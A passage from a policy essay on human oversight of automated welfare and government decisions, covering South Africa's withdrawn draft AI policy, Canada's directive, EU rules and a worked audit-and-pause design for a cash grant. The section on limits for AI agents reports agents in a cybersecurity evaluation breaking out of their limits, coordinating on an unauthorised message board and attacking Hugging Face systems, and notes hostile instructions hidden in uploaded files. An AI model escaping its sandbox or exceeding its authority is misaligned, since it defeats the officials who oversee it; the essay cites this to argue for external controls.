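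The draft also confused human control of decisions with a way of training AI, treating reinforcement learning with human feedback as part of keeping a human in the loop. In this method, people compare or rate a model's answers, and developers use their judgments to train the model to give answers that people prefer. This can all happen before anyone applies for a grant. A model trained this way could still refuse Mtshali without any official reading her application, and its supplier could claim that humans had been involved throughout.

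Other proposals were more practical:

- Every institution using AI would name an official or entity accountable for it.
- People affected by an automated decision would receive a notice in plain language and have a way to challenge it.
- The government would specify how competent a person must be to oversee high-stakes AI.
- Public bodies would assess the effects of their AI systems on human rights.

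Naming an accountable official would help people know whom to ask, which is still unclear for Kenya's health platform. But the official would also need the authority and the administrator account to change the system. Otherwise, the official could take the blame for software that someone else controls.

The draft contained no general exemption for the police or intelligence services. It treated law enforcement as a high-risk use of AI and proposed separate guidelines for it. Parliament could still include an exemption in a later law.

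### The seven proposed bodies

The department wanted to create seven new bodies.

| Proposed body | Main job | Power to override or halt |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Commission or Office | Coordinate policy and monitor progress | None stated |
| AI Ethics Board | Enforce ethical rules on bias, privacy and fairness | None stated |
| AI Regulatory Authority | Check compliance, audit systems and issue certificates | None stated, though a law could ban uncertified systems |
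| AI Ombudsperson | Let people challenge AI-driven decisions and get redress | Possibly an override |
| AI Insurance Superfund | Compensate people harmed by AI, especially when liability is unclear | None; it would pay money |
| National AI Safety Institute | Study AI safety and write guidelines | None stated |
| Integrated AI-Powered Monitoring Centre | Monitor the efficiency of public services | None stated |

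The ombudsperson could have made the most difference to an individual. "Redress" could mean a new decision, compensation, or a recommendation that the agency may ignore. Buhle Sibya would have needed an ombudsperson who could consider the purpose of the burial money and order SASSA to pay the grant.

The regulatory authority could have halted a ministry's high-risk AI system by withdrawing its certificate, if a law had barred ministries from using such systems without one. The department mentioned a licensing requirement for high-risk AI, but only as an option. The draft used both "Regulatory Authority" and "Regulatory Council" for the regulator, and added a separate forum to coordinate existing regulators.

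The independence of these bodies was also unsettled. The ethics board might have been a non-profit company, either under government influence or more independent with some public funding. A company cannot give orders to a ministry unless a law gives it that power. The communications department would have led the AI policy and overseen compliance with the rules while also promoting AI.

TechCentral, a South African technology news site, called the draft's "bureaucratic ambition" its most striking feature. The technology investor Stafford Masie warned that the government was putting governance ahead of infrastructure and could regulate the country out of the global AI economy. It is fair to criticize the number of bodies, because someone refused a grant might have had to choose among the grant tribunal, the data protection authority, the human rights commission and the new ombudsperson without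 knowing which of them could change the decision.

### The fictitious references

On 24 April, News24 reported that the draft cited academic work that did not exist. At least six of its 67 references were false, according to iAfrica's *South Africa Appoints Independent Panel to Rebuild Draft AI Policy*. Editors of three journals, including *AI & Society*, confirmed their journals had never published the articles attributed to them.

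Two days later, the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, announced that he was withdrawing the draft. According to allAfrica's *South Africa*, he said the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them properly. He said the lapse showed why "vigilant human oversight" of AI was critical.

It also shows how little oversight can achieve when nobody is assigned to check. The department had prepared the draft, Cabinet had approved it and the minister had signed the notice. Malatsi later told MPs that the department's internal checks had missed the problem, according to Zawya's *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal*. One person could have looked up the 67 references in a day or two. Each person who approved the document may have assumed that somebody else had checked them.

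The draft was formally withdrawn almost seven weeks after the withdrawal was announced. Cabinet approved the withdrawal in early June, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026). ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) reported that the notice legally withdrawing the draft appeared on 12 June, two days after the original deadline for comments. The delay mattered little because the draft was not in force, but a similar gap between announcing and ordering a halt would matter much more for a system that was refusing grants.

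The department suspended two officials while it investigated. Malatsi appointed seven experts, led by Benjamin Rosman, an AI researcher at the University of the Witwatersrand, to review the draft. They are unpaid, and their role is "strictly advisory", according to The Citizen's *AI policy collapse forces reset*. They were to check every reference, find weaknesses in the draft and make sure the new version complies with the Constitution. Malatsi told MPs that much of the draft's substance had not faced significant challenge before the false references came to light, so the new version may keep many of the same proposals.

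The department first aimed to publish the new draft for comment in January 2027, but by the end of October it expected to miss that date. Whitehead (2026), in *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*, reported that the public would not see the text until Cabinet had approved it for comment, which would not happen before March.

Any new regulator is probably years away. The original plan allowed a year after the government finalised the policy to design and fund the institutions, and another year to carry out the remaining proposals. Bodies with power over ministries would also need a law, and the draft treated legislation as only one of several options.

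### What rankings can measure

The African Union plans an index of how ready its members are for AI, and South Africa's draft proposed a National AI Maturity Index to track adoption, readiness and impact. Neither index is designed mainly to measure whether people can get a wrong decision corrected, and a government could raise its adoption score by automating more refusals.

A country's score for written commitments to human oversight can change without any change in practice. South Africa would have gained a detailed commitment in April 2026 and lost it in June, while the bank check for the distress grant continued unchanged. Readers of any such ranking, including the *Global Index on Responsible AI*, therefore need to know whether a country's oversight score reflects its documents or what its officials can do. For a grant agency, better evidence would be the share of appeals that succeed,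 how long appeals take, and whether anyone has ever stopped the system.

### Existing law or new AI law?

South Africa has no national AI policy, and so no formal national framework for AI, according to iAfrica. But its Constitution and administrative law still apply to a ministry that uses AI, which raises the question of whether African countries need new AI laws.

The African Union's strategy recommends that governments fully implement the laws they already have, which it calls "a crucial first step", and then look for gaps. In *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, Akana and King'ori similarly expect data protection laws to play a key role in regulating AI.

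Judges did not need an AI law to issue orders against South Africa's bank check, Kenya's Huduma Card and Kenya's automated traffic fines, which supports this approach. Administrative law also applies regardless of how complex the software is.

An AI law might miss some of the software that has done the most harm. South Africa's draft described AI in terms of learning, modelling data and making predictions. Kenya's insurance formula would probably count as AI under that definition, because the draft included regression among the methods of machine learning. The distress grant's bank and unemployment insurance checks are so simple that a ministry could reasonably argue that neither is AI. A law on automated decisions would cover the formula and both checks.

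The African Union's list of useful existing laws includes access to information, data protection, consumer protection and electronic transactions, but omits administrative law, which is surprising for government systems. Electronic transactions laws mainly determine when an online contract or signature is valid. They could confirm that an online application is valid, but would do little for someone who disagrees with the decision.

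The case for new law is strongest where existing law depends on someone complaining or suing, and people rarely challenge a police camera match they never hear about. A new law could require ministries to register their AI systems, get permission before using the riskiest ones and keep a working way to switch them off.

Procurement is another gap. The African Union suggests that countries may need standards for how public bodies buy AI. Such standards could require contracts to leave the agency in charge of its rules. A court reviewing one family's insurance premium cannot easily change the government's contract with its supplier.

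Opponents of new laws can argue that a second, weakly enforced law would not help in countries like Nigeria, where many firms already ignore the first. New bodies would also compete with existing regulators for money and skilled staff. In South Africa, the minister could allow new evidence in distress grant appeals without waiting for an AI policy.

Existing law is usually enough to give people reasons for decisions and a fair appeal, provided that governments follow it and pay for the staff. It is much weaker at revealing hidden systems and at controlling systems before governments start using them, so new legislation would help most there.

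## Ways to assign the power to override and to halt

A ministry that has permission to use a risky system can still wrongly refuse people. Someone then has to correct those refusals, and someone has to be able to halt the system to prevent more. Governments can give these powers to an official or an outside body. Some rules only make existing powers easier to use.

| Option | Can it correct one case? | Can it halt the system? | Main cost | Likely failure | Where it exists |
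|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named official for each system | Yes, with written authority | Yes, with the right account | Small | The official takes the blame but cannot change the software | Canada |
| Justification and approval before use | No | Only before launch | Experiments, expert review, delay | A loyal majority approves everything | Cambridge, Massachusetts, for surveillance technology |
| Appeal body that hears new evidence | Yes | No | Many reviewers | Backlogs, and no help for people who never appeal | South Africa has a tribunal, but it may not hear new evidence |
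| Regulator with power to suspend | Rarely | Yes | Lawyers and technical staff | Reluctance to confront a ministry | Morocco, for facial recognition |
| AI ombudsman | Often only by recommendation | Often only by recommendation | Investigators | Agencies ignore the advice | Apparently nowhere in Africa, though general ombudsmen exist |
| Public register of systems | No | No | Regular updating | Missing or stale entries | Canada, the Netherlands |
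| Contract clauses on access, logs and exit | They let the agency do so | They let the agency do so | Skilled negotiators | Nobody uses the clauses | Canadian federal departments |
| Written limits on AI agents | No | They let officials cut off the agent | Engineers and testers | Officials approve the agent's proposals unread | Proposed for South Africa |

Only the named official could both correct a case and stop the system directly, and that official works for the ministry that runs it.

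### Approval before use

Green doubts that reviewers can reliably catch a system's errors and would require agencies to justify each high-stakes system before using it. The agency would first explain in a written report why the decision should involve software. Green would ban some uses no matter how accurate the software became, and cites facial recognition and predictive policing as candidates.

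For other uses, who should decide depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the software is. Trustworthy software can make most decisions that need little discretion. If the software is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion, people should decide without it. In the mixed cases, people should decide by default, and the agency should add software only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

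The result of this test depends on how an agency divides its work. For South Africa's distress grant, for example, a program could add up the deposits while a person decided which disputed ones count as income.

An agency that plans to use human reviewers would also have to show that they help. Green suggests quick experiments with members of the public, followed by tests with the officials who would do the job. In 2022 Green found no policy that required such tests.

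The agency would then publish its report and seek approval from the public or an elected body. Green bases this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology after a public meeting. National agencies could publish a proposal, invite comments and answer them.

Under this procedure, Kenya's officials would have had to publish their evidence for the health insurance formula and win approval before billing anyone. They actually launched the formula days after consultants warned them about it.

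Approval is less useful where the governing party controls the approving body. It also takes time, and delay can hurt people if the existing process is slow or corrupt. Green responds that an agency that rejects an algorithm doesn't have to keep the existing process. But an agency that can't afford a better alternative will probably keep it.

### Canada's directive

Canada has required something similar of new federal systems since April 2020, under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The directive also covers software that only assists an official, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. A department therefore can't avoid the directive by having someone sign the results, as it might avoid a law on "solely" automated decisions.

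The 2023 version made an assistant deputy minister, or another person named by the department's head, responsible for each system. Its other requirements depended on the system's likely impact.

| Level | Likely impact | Who may make the final decision | Who approves the system | Expert review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Software | No special approval | None |
| II | Moderate | Software | No special approval | At least one expert |
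| III | High | A person | The department's head | At least one expert |
| IV | Very high | A person | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers | At least two experts |

The Canadian government amended its Directive on Automated Decision-Making on 24 June 2025 to strengthen senior officials' accountability and the testing of systems, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments record complaints and human overrides and use them to find faults. Correcting individual cases would then help departments correct the rule behind them.

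Departments determine a system's level with a questionnaire, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. As of May 2026, it had 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. A department that scores at least 80% on safeguards may deduct 15% from its risk score. For example, a system that scores 90 for risk, or 53% of the maximum, is in Level III, but the deduction would lower its score to 76.5, or 45%, which is Level II. Under the 2023 rules, the department would then not have needed a person to make the final decision.

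The tool also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the true one, so not knowing the answer to a question about risk lowers the score. This would be a bad rule for a ministry whose software supplier won't explain its product, and African governments that copy the questionnaire should reverse the rule.

There is little evidence about the directive's results, and there appears to be no study of whether it reduced wrong decisions. As of 2024, departments had published only 18 assessments, according to The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*. The legal scholar Teresa Scassa writes in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that departments are supposed to publish them "and some are".

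The directive also depends on staff that many African agencies lack. The tool's instructions call for a team with several kinds of expertise. Departments must consult lawyers from the start and should also involve privacy officials and diversity specialists. A central office oversees compliance. From Level II up, departments also need an expert reviewer, though the 2023 rules let them use another government institution or a paid contractor. The rule on final decisions would be the most expensive to copy, especially for a programme as large as South Africa's distress grant.

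The 2023 text required a plan for keeping high-impact services going if the software became unavailable. It didn't name anyone who could order a department to switch off a system already in use, although the Treasury Board could impose consequences for breaking the rules.

### European rules

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to bring it to a halt "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act's high-risk systems include those that decide who gets public benefits.

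Nobody can yet judge the results, because in June 2026 the EU postponed these duties. They will apply to benefit systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The technology firm Tech Jacks Solutions described this 16-month delay before the EU adopted it. Public authorities are among the organisations affected, according to the law firm Matheson's *The AI Digital Omnibus*.

A stop button is useful only if the agency knows what a safe state is. For a grant system, that is probably one in which payments continue and refusals stop. The Act also gives the power to interrupt to the organisation that uses the system, so a minister's own staff may have to stop the minister's project. African agencies might get a stop button without passing a law if they buy software that the supplier also sells in Europe, but they would have to ask for one in a system built for them.

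Britain has moved away from the ban on significant automated decisions that Kenya and Nigeria copied. Since 5 February 2026, its law has allowed most such decisions as long as the organisation provides safeguards, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Officials no longer have to find an exception to a ban, so a refused applicant depends more on having a capable reviewer. An African government that followed Britain without paying for reviewers would remove the ban and leave applicants with little protection.

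### Who could step in after launch

Naming an official who can override or halt an AI system requires few resources, and banks already do something similar. *Responsible artificial intelligence in Africa*, a study of twelve countries, suggests that governments could build on existing practices such as banks' procedures for managing their models. The official would need the authority to act, an administrator account, and protection from dismissal for using them.

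An appeal body with its own budget is better placed to disagree with the agency. It should accept appeals in person. South Africa's distress grant allowed only online appeals, which limited applicants' chances of redress, according to Polity's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). Since the appeal body can't change the rule behind the decisions, it should also report to the agency any patterns among successful appeals.

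An ombudsman investigates complaints, usually without charge, and can follow a problem across several agencies. Many ombudsmen can only recommend a remedy, but in *Economic Freedom Fighters v Speaker of the National Assembly* (2016), South Africa's Constitutional Court held that the government must carry out the remedial action of the Public Protector, the country's ombudsman, unless a court sets it aside.

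Adding a few technical specialists to an existing ombudsman's office seems better than creating a separate AI ombudsman. A separate ombudsman would first have to decide whether each complaint concerned AI, and the distress grant's bank check might not count as AI. New bodies also have trouble getting established. Zawya's *Why no African country will be self-sufficient in AI* describes councils that governments announce "without clear authority or sustained funding".

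A data protection regulator can act for everyone a system affects at once, but an order to stop using personal data could stop payments as well as refusals. Legislators should therefore let the regulator suspend refusals while payments continue. A small regulator could send in outside auditors. Nigeria already licenses data protection auditors, according to the Open Government Partnership. The regulator should choose and pay the auditors, since an auditor paid by the ministry under review has a reason to be lenient.

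### Registers and contracts

In November 2025, Canada launched a public register of more than 400 AI systems from 42 institutions (Government of Canada, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). The total includes early research and trials, so it can't be compared directly with the number of published impact assessments.

A register helps a refused applicant only if its entries contain information the applicant can use. *Legal guardrails needed for smart ID roll-out in South Africa* (Budeli, 2025) warns that the country's biometric identity cards and automated grants could weaken people's right to a fair process. The news site Joburg ETC reported proposals to publish each algorithm's data sources, error rates and known biases. For a grant, the entry should also name the office that can correct a refusal and the official who can pause the system, so that the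 agency finds out before launch if nobody holds either power.

An agency can use contracts to gain practical control over an AI system without waiting for Parliament. Arthur Sidney argues in Techpoint Africa's *Who controls AI systems once governments adopt them?* that procurement may be African governments' best tool in the near term. Governments can set terms for access, support, which changes require a new assessment, and their own ability to intervene. Sidney also warns that changing course becomes harder once public services depend on a system, so an agency has the most bargaining power before it signs.

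Canada's 2023 directive has useful wording on proprietary software. It required departments to obtain every released version and keep the right to test it, including through outside auditors. An African agency could add a yearly exercise in which its staff run the service without the supplier. This would cost money but would show whether the exit clause works.

A contract is a poor substitute for a law because it normally gives rights to the agency and the supplier but not to applicants. The Mail & Guardian's *Digitising national identity is not the solution you think it is* (2026) reports Jonathan Klaaren and Janaina Costa's finding that South Africa built its digital identity framework through commercial agreements instead of a dedicated statute. Bank customers got quick service under this arrangement, but people without a bank account had no contract to rely on.

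### Limits on AI agents

An AI agent can do more than score an application. In the Mail & Guardian article *Digital ID and AI agents must never make South Africans invisible to the state* (2026), Gleb Tsipursky gives the example of an agent told to reduce duplicate claims. After a pensioner's fingerprint check fails, the agent might change the pensioner's identity status, send details to a private company or close the file before any official has looked at the case.

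Tsipursky wants each agent to have an "authority budget", a written list of what it may read, propose and share, and which decisions need an official's approval. For a grant agency, the list might look like this:

| Task | Agent alone | With an official's approval | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | The applicant's form and payment history | Bank totals for a disputed month | Health or police records |
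| Change | A missing postcode | A birth date or bank account | The log of its own actions |
| Share | A status message to the applicant | Details sent to another public body | Details sent to a company outside the contract |
| Decide | That a form is complete | To refuse or suspend a payment | To change the income threshold |

The agency has to enforce these limits outside the agent. An instruction not to suspend grants is weak protection if the agent's account lets it suspend them. A database that rejects the command works even when the agent misunderstands the instruction or tries to get around it.

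Agents have bypassed controls before. During an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation, models broke out of their intended limits and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from METR, a research group that tests AI systems, found about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents using an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. A grant agent would have a very different task, but the case is a good reason not to rely on an agent's cooperation. Officials should be able to cancel its access at the database, and Tsipursky would require them to demonstrate that they can.

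Tsipursky also suggests including conflicting instructions and invitations to skip approval in test files. Real applicants could upload files with such instructions. The agency should limit how many actions an agent may propose, as well as which types, because an agent allowed to propose suspensions could propose 10,000 overnight, far more than an official could properly review.

### A design for a cash grant

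Suppose a country pays 200,000 people a grant of $20 a month. Every month, software checks incomes and produces 10,000 refusals, some for new applicants and some for current recipients. Local offices have trained reviewers, and a separate appeal body hears new evidence.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit | What happens to payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The agency sends the reason and the address of a local office | Same day | Existing recipients get 14 days to object before payments stop |
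| Override | A local reviewer considers the evidence and records a reason | 10 days after an objection | Existing recipients who objected stay on the payment list; new applicants wait |
| Late review | The payment office | Day 11 | New applicants are paid too, until the reviewer decides |
| Appeal | The appeal body decides the case afresh | 30 days | Payments stop, but start again if the body is late; winners also get back pay |
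| Pause of refusals | The programme's head, at any time; compulsory if an audit finds too many errors | 2 days after the audit result | The software still approves people, and those it would refuse get paid until a reviewer confirms the refusal |
| Backup order to pause | The chair of the appeal body | 5 days after the audit result | As above |
| Restart | The chair of the appeal body, after a new audit | No fixed date | Automated refusals resume |

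The agency would recover interim payments only from people who had lied. Otherwise an honest applicant might be afraid to object.

A pause would cost up to $200,000 a month, or 5% of the grant's monthly budget. If 12% of the refusals were wrong, $24,000 of this would go to 1,200 people who should have been paid, and $176,000 to 8,800 people who did not qualify. The agency would need about 24 reviewers to spend 20 minutes on each of the 10,000 refusals. A reserve of $600,000, or 1.25% of the annual budget, would cover the payments for three months, so that the treasury couldn't block a pause by saying there was no money.

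### The statistical trigger

The share of wrong refusals at which an audit triggers a pause should depend on how much harm the government thinks a wrong refusal does compared with a wrong payment. Pausing when 10% of refusals are wrong means paying nine people who don't qualify for each one who does. On a simple count, this is worthwhile only if a wrong refusal does at least nine times as much harm as a wrong payment. If legislators think it does four times as much harm, the limit should be 20%. A lower limit may still make sense if the threat of a pause makes the agency repair its software.

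Suppose legislators choose 10%. Every three months, an auditor picks 400 refusals at random and investigates each one thoroughly. If 48 prove wrong, the rate in the sample is 12%, but the rate among all refusals may differ by chance. The usual 95% range is:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Here *p* is the share of the sample that was wrong and *n* is the sample size. With 400 files the range is about 8.8% to 15.2%. The limit lies inside that range, so the auditor can't tell whether the true error rate is above it. If the auditor checks 1,600 files and again finds 12% wrong, the range is about 10.4% to 13.6%, all of it above the limit.

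The auditor can save work by starting with 400 files. If 54 or more are wrong, the whole range is above 10% and the agency must pause. If 29 or fewer are wrong, the range is below 10% and refusals continue. For any number in between, the auditor adds 1,200 files, and the agency must pause if more than 160 of the 1,600 are wrong.

This last step deliberately uses a plain count. A stricter rule would require the whole range to be above 10%, which takes 186 wrong files. If a system's true error rate on refusals were 12%, that rule would fail to pause it in about 30% of audits, while the plain count would pause it in about 99%. The plain count would also pause a system with a true error rate of 9% in about 7% of audits, which seems a reasonable trade-off.

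Legislators must also define a wrong refusal. If the auditor only repeats the bank's sum, Buhle Sibya's refusal over the burial money counts as correct and the trigger never works. The auditor should use all the evidence now available to check whether the person met the legal conditions for the grant. Successful appeals can't replace the random sample, because people who appeal differ from those who don't.

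### Speed and independence

The programme's head could pause refusals in an afternoon, but depends on the minister for promotion. A judge is more independent but usually much slower. In the example, each week of delay produces about 280 more wrong refusals.

The design lets an insider stop refusals quickly but leaves the decision to restart them to an outsider. Pausing too readily wastes up to $200,000 of public money a month, but restarting too early leaves people without food, and a minister may pressure an insider to restart. The same arrangement could be wrong for speed cameras, where a needless halt might lead to deaths.

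Greater certainty also takes more time. At an hour per file, three investigators could check 400 files in about a month, and nine investigators would need another month to check the next 1,200. The programme's head could pause refusals during that second month without waiting for the result, which is one reason to let that official act before the trigger requires it.

### Testing the design

Suppose the minister tells the programme's head to ignore the trigger. After five days the chair of the appeal body orders the pause, and the auditor publishes the result so that applicants' organisations know about it. If refusals continue, a court only has to decide whether the audit result exceeded the limit and whether the agency is still refusing people automatically, which is much easier to prove than a constitutional violation. The payment log should show whether the agency has complied, which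 was hard to establish in the case of Kenya's traffic fines.

The trigger would have to be in a statute, because a minister could amend a regulation. The statute should also keep the pause in force during an appeal, or the government could undo it by appealing, as happened with South Africa's distress grant. A minister might still appoint a friendly chair or cut the auditor's budget. A government with a firm majority could repeal the whole arrangement, though it would have to do so in public.

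A contractor that withholds access is easier to plan for. The agency should run the last step itself, so that a refusal takes effect only when its own payment office removes a name. It can then pause refusals for existing recipients by paying last month's list, even if the contractor doesn't respond. New applicants are harder to protect because their forms may exist only on the contractor's computers. Sending the agency a copy of the forms every night would solve most of this problem, and local offices could accept paper forms in an emergency.

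The contractor might also withhold the sampled files from the auditor. The audit rules could count every file that doesn't arrive within five days as a wrong refusal, so that withholding files would make the pause more likely.

Staffing is the hardest requirement to meet. Two reviewers working 140 hours a month each could handle 840 cases of 20 minutes. If one in ten refused people objected, the reviewers would receive 1,000 cases a month and fall behind by 160. After six months, 960 people would be waiting. Applicants would be reasonably well protected, but the agency could be paying those waiting up to $19,200 a month because it had not hired enough staff to check their claims.

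The two people who make the decisions couldn't also carry out the audit or hear the appeals. A small audit wouldn't help much, because if 12 files out of 100 were wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would run from about 5.6% to 18.4%. Several agencies could share an auditor and an appeal body, much as the Open Government Partnership suggests that local governments without enough expertise evaluate systems together.

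The two-person office could manage a smaller programme with 300 refusals a month. Spending 20 minutes on each refusal would take its staff about 100 hours a month, so the office would not need to let software refuse anyone. With 10,000 refusals a month and no prospect of more staff, the agency should check incomes less often, choose a simpler rule that fewer people will dispute, or use the software only to approve people.
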